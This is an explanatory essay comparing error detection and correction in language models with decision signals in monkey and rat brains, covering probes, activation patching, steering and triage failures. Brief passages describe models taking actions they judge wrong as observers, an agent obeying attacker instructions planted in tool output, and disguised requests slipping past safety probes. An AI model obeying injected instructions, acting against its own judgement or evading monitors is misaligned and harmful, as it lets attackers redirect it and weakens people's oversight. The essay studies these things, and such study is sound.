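Kumaran and colleagues also showed Gemma wrong answers written by another model, each labelled "the candidate's answer". Gemma endorsed 31% of the plausible ones and 2% of those unrelated to the question, compared with 59% of its own wrong answers to the same questions. Gemma's own mistakes are, by selection, the wrong answers it found most plausible, which could explain the gap without any favouritism.

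### A signal just after the answer

An earlier study, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), had suggested where to look for the second signal. It found that Gemma seems to form its confidence at the line break right after its answer, before anyone asks for a rating. When the researchers replaced the line break's activations with those from a less confident trial, Gemma's stated confidence fell, though the question and answer were the same. Activations there explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for several measures based on token probabilities.

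In the newer study, a layer 30 probe at the same position, the line break, predicted with an AUROC of 0.958 whether Gemma would flag its wrong answers, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of Gemma's token probabilities and stated confidence. Even when Gemma endorsed a wrong answer, the probe predicted fairly well whether Gemma would later change that answer.

To test whether this information affects the verdict, the researchers ran another 1,000 trials, replacing the input for every token of the answer with an average from other trials. Gemma could no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and its $d'$ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original activations at one position and one layer at a time.

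| Position restored | Best layer | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 15 | 1.23 |
| Line break after the answer | 30 | 0.89 |
| Next token after the line break | None | No recovery |
| Ninth token after the line break | None | No recovery |
| Last token of the prompt | 35 | 1.25 |

Restoring the line break alone therefore recovered about three quarters of the lost sensitivity. Restoring the two positions shortly after it recovered none, although probes could also predict the verdict from those positions.

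Removing the trial-specific information from the line break alone had almost no effect. In the middle layers, removing it from both the line break and the last answer token did more damage than disrupting the last answer token alone. In layer 27, $d'$ fell to 0.31 instead of 0.82. The two positions seem to carry much the same information, so either can partly make up for the loss of the other.

### Whether the model can tell which errors it can fix

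Kumaran and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the line break carries information about whether Gemma has the knowledge to correct an error. Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, its outputs did not predict which changes would succeed, while the probe did so with an AUROC of only 0.614. A classifier given only the words and lengths of the questions and answers reached 0.585 at predicting whether the second answer was right, although it may not have covered exactly the same cases. The evidence for the claim is weak for Gemma's own trivia errors.

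The same kind of probe reached 0.679 on Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model, and 0.862 when Gemma had to judge how one sentence related to another. It also scored above 0.8 on wrong answers written by another model. But Gemma had usually answered those questions correctly the first time, so the probe may mostly be predicting whether Gemma knows the answer. There also doesn't seem to be a general signal that a model can fix an error, because probes trained on trivia did little better than chance on the sentence task, and probes trained on the sentence task failed on trivia too.

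The interventions tested only whether Gemma detected errors, not whether altering the line break would make it correct more of them. Kumaran and colleagues propose using the signal to decide when a model should try again, which requires only that the signal be decodable. With an AUROC of 0.614, decisions based on it would often be wrong.

### The same error from the model or from a user

Some models leave an error uncorrected even when they have the knowledge to fix it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by inserting the same error into either a model's own reply or a user's message. In one example, the question is 1 + 1 and the inserted answer is 3. The model explained that the answer was 2 when the error came from the user, but stopped writing when the error appeared in its own reply.

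Let $A_{\text{own}}$ and $A_{\text{user}}$ be the shares of trials in which a model reaches the right final answer despite an error in its own reply or the user's message. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

It is 0 if the model does equally well in both conditions and 1 if it never recovers from an error in its own reply. Across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning, the average was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply reduced it by 89.3%. These are the average shares of right final answers:

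| Type of error | User's message | Model's reply | Model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a trivial question | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Error written into a school maths solution | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Real model error in harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The effect of "Wait" suggests that missing knowledge doesn't explain most of these failures. However, the two conditions differ in more than who made the error. A user's message calls for a reply, whereas a model that has just written "The answer is 3" has reached a natural place to stop. "Wait" may help partly because it forces the model to continue. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from the effect of position in the conversation.

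The benchmark also scores only the final answer, so it does not show whether a model that failed to correct its own reply missed the error or detected it and continued without correcting it.

Tsui also shrank the blind spot of Llama 3.1 8B by 76.0% by training it on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. Part of this came from the model getting worse at correcting users' errors, where its score on the trivial questions fell from about 80% to 68%. But its score for errors in its own replies rose from about 14% to 62%, so most of the improvement came from the model getting better at correcting itself. Models trained for long reasoning had little or no blind spot to begin with.

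Tsui then tried to change the behaviour by altering the model's activations. Subtracting the average activations for users' errors from those for the model's own errors gave a direction representing the difference in role. Steering Llama against this direction in layer 13 raised its score on the school maths errors from 1.9% to 31.4%, while a random direction of the same size had almost no effect. Llama scored 65.2% when the errors were in the user's message. Moderate steering also helped on the trivial questions, but stronger steering undid much of the gain.

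This is a case of control through an internal state, but the direction represented whose turn it was, not whether the answer was wrong. "Wait" barely moved the activations along that direction, so there seem to be at least two ways to trigger a correction.

The 64.5% figure is a poor guide to how often models fail to fix their natural errors. When Tsui showed models errors they had made but attributed them to a user, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. Inserted errors are often ones the model would never have made. Models tend to leave natural errors uncorrected even when they are attributed to a user, because the models find them convincing, as Gemma did with its own wrong answers.

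### Trying again without knowing more

Telling a model that it is wrong removes the need for it to detect the error. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) did this with five models on a four-option maths task. When the models simply reviewed their answers, they changed wrong ones 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to detect errors. Yet no model's accuracy changed by more than 1.4 percentage points. Paid human participants improved from 83% to 88% on average under the same conditions.

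When Tao and colleagues told the models that an answer was wrong, the models fixed between 17% and 41% of their errors. Picking one of the other three options at random would have fixed 33%. Two models fixed only 17%, either because they repeated their original answers or because they favored another wrong option. Gemma's success rate of about a third on trivia is respectable by comparison, because it had no list of options to choose from.

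A model can also correct errors that it does not detect. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. A model that solves a problem again can reach a different answer without judging that the first was wrong. People similarly correct eye movements they never noticed making. The models were worse at correcting errors when given their own guesses about where the errors were, probably because many of the guesses were wrong.

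*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest description of models detecting errors without fixing them. The researchers trained models on reasoning that contained artificial errors followed by corrections. Even when a model caught its own error, it often repeated the original mistake. Wu and colleagues attribute much of the method's failure to differences between artificial errors and the errors models actually make, which is another reason not to generalize from inserted errors.

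### Whether this is knowing better and acting worse

Philosophers use the word *akrasia* for acting against one's own better judgement. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) considers whether an AI agent can be akratic in its beliefs, which means believing something while also believing that its present evidence does not justify that belief. For example, an agent might keep believing that some software has a security flaw while accepting a reviewer's warning that its analysis was probably defective.

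Agolli argues that such an agent may be doing the right thing. In a hypothetical case, a reliable reviewer has criticized 1,000 conclusions, of which only 100 rest on sound reasoning. An internal signal that tracks sound reasoning leads the agent to keep 140 of them, 95 sound and 45 unsound. The agent can't use that signal when it assesses its own conclusions, so it relies on another clue and judges 101 of the 140 unjustified, although 57 of those 101 are sound. Its self-assessment is correct for 920 of the 1,000 conclusions but wrong for most of those it keeps despite judging them unjustified. A rule that forced the agent to drop every conclusion it judged unjustified would therefore remove more sound conclusions than unsound ones from the 140.

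Agolli chose these numbers to show that the situation is possible, and acknowledges that no study has found a real system that fits. Gemma is a poor candidate because it kept only 12 of the 540 wrong answers it had flagged. Agolli's case also requires a signal that guides what the agent keeps but does not reach its self-assessment, whereas the signal at Gemma's line break predicts both its verdict and its revisions.

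Gemma's outputs may also not express beliefs at all. Agolli points out that two conflicting answers to two prompts are not enough to show that they do. A belief should serve as a premise in the agent's further reasoning and guide what it does, and the judgement against it should affect how the agent qualifies or checks its conclusion. Asking for a trivia answer and then a one-letter verdict tests neither. Calling an answer wrong is also different from judging that one had no good reason to give it.

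Ordinary akrasia, which concerns action, may describe other cases better. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes models that judge an action wrong when asked as observers, then take it when placed in the same situation as agents. That is closer to acting against one's own judgement, although a model's answer as an observer may not be the judgement it applies when it acts.

Agolli recommends checking an answer when a model assesses it negatively, but not automatically withdrawing it. For Gemma, even withdrawal would have worked reasonably well, because about five in six of the answers it flagged were wrong. Withholding them all would have removed 540 wrong answers and roughly 110 right ones. Looking up the flagged answers in a reliable source would probably have been better still, since most of Gemma's replacements for its wrong answers were also wrong.

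## Monkey brain signals that predict a choice without being needed for it

In Gemma, probes could predict a verdict from positions where restoring the original activations did not bring it back. Neuroscientists met a similar problem in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region towards the back of the monkey brain whose activity predicts choices unusually well. In 2016, researchers silenced the area and found that monkeys chose almost as accurately as before, although many neuroscientists had taken its activity to be the decision itself.

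### Why the activity looked like a decision

In the moving-dots task, a monkey keeps its eyes on a central point while dots move nearby. Some dots move together in one direction and the rest move at random. The task gets harder as fewer dots move together. The monkey then looks at one of two targets to report the direction and earns a reward if it is right.

Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT, also called V5) respond to the motion. Neurons in LIP respond when the monkey plans to look at a particular place. If one of the targets is in that place, the LIP neurons' firing rises or falls while the monkey is still watching the dots. *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making* describes how the firing climbs more steeply when the motion is stronger, yet reaches about the same level just before the monkey looks at the target. We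 would expect this from a running total of the evidence that triggers a choice when it reaches a threshold.

Researchers had also changed monkeys' decisions by electrically stimulating LIP. But Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) point out in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* that stimulation can also activate areas connected to LIP.

### Silencing the two areas

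Katz and colleagues worked with two macaques and used striped patches instead of dots. They first measured how well each neuron's firing predicted the monkey's choice when exactly the same ambiguous motion appeared repeatedly, so that differences in the picture could not explain differences in firing. Their measure, *choice probability*, is the AUROC for distinguishing the two choices using the neuron's firing.

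They then injected muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing, and confirmed with electrodes that the neurons had gone quiet. To measure the effect on behaviour, they fitted a curve to the monkey's choices:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(x-\alpha)}}$$

Here $P$ is the chance of choosing one of the targets, $x$ is the strength of the motion towards that target, $\beta$ is the monkey's sensitivity and $\alpha$ is its bias.

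| Area | Average choice probability | Sessions with the drug | Loss of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT | 0.54 | 6 | 68.5% |
| LIP | 0.70 | 21 | 3.7% (not significant) |

If an unbiased monkey was right 90% of the time at some strength of motion, a 68.5% loss of sensitivity would reduce its accuracy to 67%, and a 3.7% loss would reduce it to 89%. The LIP experiment also had enough data to make a true loss of more than about 10% unlikely, judging by the reported test statistic.

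The drug did affect behaviour when it was in LIP. In a control task, the monkeys earned the same reward for looking at either of two remembered targets. With LIP silenced on one side of the brain, they chose the target on the opposite side of the scene about 9% less often, and their eye movements to that side became slightly less accurate.

It may seem odd that the area with the weaker link to choices mattered more, but a simple model produces this result. If a neuron's activity has a correlation $\rho$ with the quantity that determines the choice, and both vary normally, then:

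$$\text{choice probability} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Suppose the choice depends on the total activity of 100 motion neurons that vary independently and by the same amount. Each neuron's activity has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$ with the total, which gives a choice probability of about 0.545. Silencing all 100 would leave the monkey guessing. Now suppose a neuron elsewhere receives a copy of the decision, which accounts for only 19% of the variation in its firing. Its correlation is about 0.44 and its choice probability is 0.70, but silencing it would not affect the choice. Real neurons in MT do not vary independently, so the close match with the measured values is partly luck. Still, we would expect a copy of the decision to predict choices well.

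Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015) found a similar result in rats. In *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, they silenced a frontal and a parietal area whose activity tracked accumulating evidence about sounds. Silencing the frontal area impaired the rats' decisions, but silencing the parietal area did not. Katz and colleagues cite the parietal result as a parallel to their own.

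### Deficits that fade

In 2019, Zhou and Freedman found that LIP mattered in a related task. UChicago Medicine's *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions* explains that their monkeys reported the direction of moving dots by looking at a green or a red spot. Silencing LIP impaired these decisions, and the monkeys recovered when the drug wore off. Freedman concludes that LIP helps to interpret what the monkey sees more than it helps to choose a movement. Katz and colleagues had allowed for this possibility. In their main experiment, the silenced neurons covered the place where a target appeared, and they noted that nobody had yet tested silencing the neurons that covered the place where the motion appeared.

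Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, suspected that other neurons had made up for the loss. They silenced LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys and followed the monkeys' choices from trial to trial. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

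In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often than before. In pooled data from the sessions that began with a clear bias, the monkeys were right on only about 60% of early trials when that target was correct, but on 80–100% when the other target was. The difference shrank over a few hundred trials and had almost disappeared by trial 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the initial bias also weakened from one session to the next.

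The silenced neurons had not recovered. When the researchers offered two of the monkeys treats on both sides at the end of a session, the monkeys still strongly preferred the treat on the unaffected side. They had compensated only in the task they were practising.

Compensation at this speed does not fully explain the earlier null result. Katz and colleagues' sessions typically lasted about 400 trials, so averaging over a session would have diluted a fading bias but probably not hidden it. They also looked for changes within and between sessions and found none, even in 13 sessions where they tested the monkeys while the drug was still going in. Jeurissen and colleagues add that they silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue, so neurons at the edge of the smaller silenced region in the earlier study might have taken over more quickly. They also suspect the striped patches were so conspicuous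 that the monkeys had little need to add up evidence over time, although Katz and colleagues had found no effect in two sessions with ordinary dots.

Even if these explanations are right, the new result supports a narrower claim than the original theory. Silencing LIP mostly shifted the monkeys' criterion for choosing one side, and its effect on their sensitivity was inconsistent. Jeurissen and colleagues compare the shift to the effect of changing how often each answer is correct. They argue that sensitivity might survive because LIP in the other half of the brain also carries evidence for both options. That is reasonable, but it means their experiment shows only that LIP influences choices, not that it adds up the evidence. The two groups' results are also more alike than their conclusions, since Katz and colleagues saw the same reluctance to choose one side in their control task.

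Other experiments make it harder to equate LIP activity with accumulated evidence. In *A conflict between spatial selection and evidence accumulation in area LIP* (2022), Seideman, Stanford and Salinas had two monkeys judge motion under time pressure. As the monkeys saw more evidence, their accuracy rose steeply, but the LIP signal for the chosen target got weaker.

Silencing the superior colliculus, which helps direct the eyes, had a more specific effect. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, monkeys with one side silenced behaved as if they needed 31.9% more accumulated evidence before choosing the target on the opposite side. The researchers had predicted this kind of change if the colliculus detects when the evidence is sufficient. The result is therefore better evidence that the brain uses the colliculus's activity to make the choice than a general drop in performance would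 be.

### Choice signals in silenced tissue

An area can be necessary for a decision and still contain signals that predict the decision without influencing it. In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) separated these signals from ones that do influence the decision in four monkeys. They recorded local field potentials, voltages that reflect the activity of many cells around an electrode, including the input those cells receive. They recorded from MT while two monkeys judged moving dots, and from V4, another visual area, while the other two matched shapes.

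Muscimol stopped the local neurons from firing, and the monkeys got worse at both tasks. But weaker field potentials remained, because signals from elsewhere still reached the silenced tissue. Hou and colleagues compared choice probabilities before and after the silencing, using stimuli the monkeys found equally difficult.

| Frequency of the signal | Before | After silencing |
|---|---|---|
| 70–150 Hz | 0.521 | 0.501 |
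| 30–70 Hz | 0.526 | 0.521 |

The slower signal predicted choices about as well as before, although the neurons around the electrode could no longer send signals to other neurons. That signal must have reached them from a source also related to the choice. Even slower signals, from 5 to 30 Hz, partly reflected whether the monkey had been right on the previous trial.

These effects are small, and the two rows are not equally strong evidence. Hou and colleagues think the fast signal reflects activity that contributes to the decision, because it vanished when the neurons stopped firing. But this signal closely follows local firing, so it would have vanished whether or not that firing influenced the choice. It is harder to find another explanation for why the slower signal survived.

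The researchers could also still decode what the monkey was looking at. In V4, a classifier using the fast signal identified the stimulus 62.6% of the time before silencing and 61.6% after, so an outside observer could read information from tissue that had stopped sending it anywhere. In MT, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 51.9%, which was not a significant drop but left little to decode.

### Patterns that behaviour ignores

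Researchers who scan human brains can rarely silence an area, so they need another way to tell which decodable information people use. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* describes one way, which is to check whether decoding works better on trials people get right. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher applied this test in 2007 to brain areas whose activity patterns revealed what kind of object a person was viewing, and concluded that only some of the patterns were "read out in task performance".

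This test rules out some candidates, because a pattern that is equally clear on right and wrong trials probably isn't what limits performance, but the test can't confirm the rest. LIP would have easily passed a similar one, since its activity followed the monkeys' choices much more closely than MT's did.

### Compensation in brains and in language models

If altering a state has no effect, the state may be a mere copy, or something else may have compensated. Jeurissen and colleagues summarize the second possibility as "causation does not imply necessity", but they do not know which neurons compensated in their monkeys. A scanning study, *Functional imaging reveals rapid reorganization of cortical activity after parietal inactivation*, suggests some candidates. After researchers silenced LIP in monkeys, activity increased in frontal, parietal and temporal areas on both sides of the brain when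 the monkeys chose the target on the affected side.

Something similar happens in language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might teach it to cope with damage. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same behaviour, known as self-repair, after removing single attention heads from models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, and it sometimes overshot, leaving the model with more of the original effect than before.

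Rushing and Nanda identified two causes. Removing a component can change the size of the residual stream, and the final rescaling step may then amplify what remains. A few late neurons also normally counteract an earlier head's output, and they do so less when that head is removed.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the second kind of repair is part of the network's normal operation, not a reaction to damage. Suppose one neuron adds 4 points to the right answer's lead, and a later neuron responds to it by taking 1 point away, leaving a lead of 3. If we remove the first neuron, the second has nothing to respond to, so the lead falls by 3 points instead of 4. The network seems to have repaired a quarter of the damage, but the second neuron still responds to its input in the same way as before.

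To test this, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal $\lambda$ in those neurons from 1, its normal value, through 0, where it favoured neither answer, to −1, its value for the opposite statement. They then measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the right verdict:

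$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 followed a sloping line as it weakened, whereas a backup that switched on only after a loss would stay flat and then jump. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the results at two values in between. The slope was negative in 52 components, so they opposed the signal in the intact model and opposed it less as it weakened. The researchers selected components linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. But seven of the ten attention heads they could test in GPT-2 Small, on a different task, behaved the same way.

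A standing opposition of this kind would soften the loss from the first trial, so it would not explain why Jeurissen's monkeys were clearly impaired at first and improved with practice. A language model's weights do not change during a run, so any compensation is already at work when researchers measure the output. They can't detect the deficit by testing early, but they can hold later components at their original values to see what the model would have done without the compensation. Without such a check, steering that changed nothing is hard to interpret, as in the medical triage test by Basu and colleagues.

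## Medical emergencies a language model registers but does not flag

Basu and colleagues tested whether a model's internal state could be used to correct its dangerous mistakes. They collected 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of which contained a hazard, and asked models whether anything in the descriptions needed action. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from 2024, a probe separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. In its answers, the model flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. Basu and colleagues call this a 53-point gap between knowledge and action, though the actual gap is smaller. None of the four methods they tried came close to closing it, and two of those methods were the same.

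### Four attempts to correct the answers

The first attempt used a different model, Steerling-8B. It has a concept bottleneck, which means it passes information through named concepts, 33,732 in this case, and researchers can set each one to any value from 0 to 1. For each case, Basu and colleagues changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with hazards.

They made the other attempts on Qwen. They trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 14, found 3,695 features associated with hazards, and set the strongest to their average level in the hazards Qwen had flagged, or to twice that level. They also computed a direction from the average activations for flagged and missed hazards:

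$$v = \frac{\bar h_{\text{flagged}} - \bar h_{\text{missed}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{flagged}} - \bar h_{\text{missed}} \rVert}$$

Their third method, which they call activation patching, adds this direction at layer 22. Their fourth, which they call steering with a truthfulness separator vector, adds it at layer 23 using the same formula, so the two are one method applied to neighbouring layers.

| Change | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
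|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Steerling, random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Qwen, autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Qwen, direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Qwen, direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

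Basu and colleagues think the concepts failed because they contribute little to Steerling's output. Almost all concept activations (99.92%) were below 0.01, and the chosen concepts were barely more active in flagged hazards than in missed ones. But that explanation makes it odd that switching off random concepts changed so many answers. The best setting is also odd, because it switched the hazard concepts off, which should have made the model flag fewer hazards.

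Steerling was bad at the task to begin with, flagging 35% of all hazards and 30% of harmless cases. It flagged 36% of the physician-written hazards used in this test. Flagging each of those hazards at random with a 36% probability would fix 36% of the misses and break 64% of the detections. The random concepts had close to the same effect, so Steerling may have had no stable judgement to correct.

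To explain the autoencoder result, Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. They did not measure this, and compensation is usually incomplete, so it does not easily explain why no answers changed. Even a random direction at the lowest strength changed 14 of Qwen's answers. The edit may instead have been too small or may not have reached the rest of the network.

Basu and colleagues also used the logit lens, an older relative of the J-lens that applies the model's output matrix directly to an earlier layer. Words such as "911" and "ambulance" ranked about 13,000th out of 152,000 on average, even in the last layer and for hazards that Qwen flagged. They conclude that the model spreads information about hazards across many directions. The low ranks are weak evidence for this, because the lens mostly shows the next word, and few triage answers begin with words like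 these.

The direction at layer 23 gave the best result, raising the number of flagged hazards from 65 to 80. Basu and colleagues think it captures only part of the difference between flagged and missed hazards. At strength 5, a random direction corrected 3 misses but caused 9 new ones, so the choice of direction probably mattered. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10.

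More seriously, the comparison counts only hazards. A vector that made Qwen write "call your doctor" to everyone would fix every miss without adding any errors to the count. Unless we know how often Qwen flagged harmless cases, we can't tell whether steering made it better at recognizing hazards or just more likely to flag anything.

The same direction separated flagged from missed hazards with an AUROC of 0.814. Basu and colleagues infer from this that the model "knows that it knows" but fails to act. A simpler explanation is that the direction predicts the model's answer because activations in layer 23 of 28 help produce that answer.

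### How large the gap is

The 53-point gap comes from subtracting a sensitivity of 45.1% from an AUROC of 98.2%, which are different quantities. It is fairer to compare Qwen's answers with the probe's yes-or-no decisions, which were 96.25% accurate at layer 23. That is 15 errors in 400 cases, so the probe missed at most 15 of the 144 hazards, and its sensitivity was at least about 90%.

Qwen's sensitivity was also higher than 45%. Basu and colleagues counted an answer as a warning only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". But the prompt said that a care coordinator had shared the message, so Qwen often gave advice such as contacting the patient's healthcare provider, which the list did not cover. The list also left out "contact doctor", which the prompt gave as an example of a recommended action. With a refined list, Qwen's sensitivity rose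 to 73%, leaving the probe ahead by 17 to 27 points.

The original list could have biased the estimates of the corrections, although Basu and colleagues say it did not, because they used it both before and after steering. If the refined list kept all the original detections, 40 of the 79 supposed misses already contained a suitable warning. Steering could appear to correct one of these just by changing the wording.

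The mix of cases raises a different doubt, about the probe itself:

| Source | Hazards | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician | 132 | 68 |
| Real patient messages | 12 | 188 |

A classifier could do well here by recognizing the source and ignoring the medicine. If it called every physician-written case a hazard, it would catch 132 of 144 hazards and raise false alarms on 68 of 256 harmless cases. Counting ties as half, its AUROC would be:

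$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{132}{144}-\frac{68}{256}\right)\approx 0.83$$

Basu and colleagues do not make this calculation, and the probe scores in their appendix combine the two sources. But the same counts show that the source can't explain everything. The probe's AUROC covers 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of a hazard and a harmless case. In 132 × 68 = 8,976 of them, a physician wrote both cases. Suppose that every pair the probe ranked wrongly was one of these. Its AUROC on physician-written cases would still be about:

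$$1-\frac{(1-0.9816)\times 36{,}864}{8{,}976}\approx 0.92$$

So the probe could distinguish hazards from harmless cases even when a physician had written both. For real messages, the same argument gives a lower bound of only about 0.70, because so few of them were hazards.

The probe may still have relied on simple cues in the wording. It scored 0.964 at the earliest layer, before Qwen had done much processing. Comparing the probe with a classifier that only counted words, like the one Laubrock used, would show how much of its success depended on Qwen.

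The probe also had an advantage over Qwen because it learned from labelled examples what the physicians considered a hazard. Their hazards included 21 cases about privacy and 26 about taking medicines as prescribed or checking medication lists. Qwen had to infer from the prompt that these counted as "any clinical hazard requiring action". Some of the remaining gap may therefore reflect different criteria for what to flag.

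*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that models register emergencies, based on a single set of 60 vignettes. Probes identified emergencies from the text of the vignette with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in three open models. At the last position before a multiple-choice answer, the AUROC fell to 0.87 in Gemma 3 4B, 0.84 in Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 in Qwen3-8B.

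Qwen3-8B still chose an acceptable answer in 75% of cases, so much of the information it needed probably reached the output in a form the probe could not read, rather than fading before the model could use it. The researchers probed only one layer in each model, through an autoencoder whose reconstruction error for Qwen was about 34%.

After these corrections, Qwen 2.5 7B still missed about 27% of the hazards. A trained probe could have caught most of those, but the study does not establish that Qwen had judged these patients to be in danger and then failed to say so.

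### Changing the threshold with an instruction

Some missed emergencies may come from a badly placed threshold, which is easier to change than a model's internal state. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues examined this in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), using vignettes on which ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, had recognized only 48% of emergencies. They asked several newer models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation.

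If missing an emergency costs $C_{\text{miss}}$ and an unnecessary referral costs $C_{\text{false}}$, a model that minimizes the expected cost should refer a patient when the probability of an emergency exceeds:

$$p^* = \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as making an unnecessary referral, the threshold for referring a patient is a 1/11, or about 9%, probability of an emergency. The models' stated probabilities ranked the patients well, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99. Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, that a miss was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral. The share of emergencies it referred then rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

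A lower threshold alone would normally produce more unnecessary referrals, so the instruction seems to have done more than lower the threshold. It may have brought the model's decisions closer to its own probabilities. No single threshold can explain why ChatGPT Health had caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same false-alarm rate.

The AUROCs are less impressive than they look, because the 64 emergencies came from only four vignettes, each with 16 variants. On a broader set with 640 urgent cases, many of them borderline, the AUROCs were 0.88 to 0.94. The instructions also had little effect on GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning, so they might not have helped a model as small as Qwen 2.5 7B. Still, an instruction is easy to test before anyone edits activations.

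The measured error rate also depends on how researchers collect and score the answers. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), six models underestimated the urgency of those four vignettes in 17% of answers to the original multiple-choice prompt. The rate was 50% when the vignettes read like ordinary patient messages and the models answered freely, but 21% when the models had to answer the same messages with a letter. In every free-text error, the model recommended seeing a doctor the same day, which the scale counted as less than an emergency.

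### Retraining the model or adding an alarm

Basu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that retraining might succeed where steering failed, because it changes how the model produces its answers. Training has improved behaviour in other studies, including Anthropic's on honesty and Tsui's on self-correction. Retraining would also teach a model which cases the physicians want flagged. But it changes the activations, so anyone using a probe would have to recheck the probe afterwards.

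Their other suggestion is to leave the model's answers alone and use the probe as an alarm that sends suspicious cases to a person. The signal then only has to be decodable, as with the robot that corrected itself using a volunteer's EEG. *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a study of probes for made-up answers, supports this approach. Steering with the probes failed in all seven models it tested. However, in every model above 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its output detected errors at least as well as the probes did. The probes' main advantage was that they could raise an alarm before the model wrote anything. A triage probe should likewise have to outperform simply asking the model for a probability.

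Another reason to use probes is that they need little extra compute, since they reuse activations the model has already computed. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) proposed them as a first filter, with a more compute-intensive model checking what they flag. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe work at Google DeepMind that informed the use of probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

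Some simple probes failed badly. One missed 99% of attacks in prompts that also contained hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code, because it averaged its score over every token and a short harmful request barely changed the average. A probe that took the highest weighted average over any ten neighbouring tokens missed 3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% when asked to do the same job. A triage probe could similarly miss one alarming sentence in a long medical record.

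The best arrangement used the probe for clear cases and passed the rest, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination produced fewer weighted errors than either did alone, though the error bars were wide. Disguised attacks were still hard to detect. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests missed 42% of requests that another model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories, while Flash missed 21%. Patients seldom try to evade an alarm, so this weakness matters less for triage.

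A high AUROC does not guarantee a useful alarm. Suppose a probe scores 6% of harmless cases above every hazard and the other 94% below every hazard. Its AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold that flags at most 5% of harmless cases will catch no hazards.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a similar case. An agent based on Qwen 2.5 7B read tool output that contained an attacker's instructions, and a probe predicted whether the agent would obey them. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Gao had planned for at least 40 unsafe cases and considers the evidence insufficient. On two other benchmarks, monitors that combined activations with visible text had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 and caught 64% and 72% of the target cases with the same false-alarm target.

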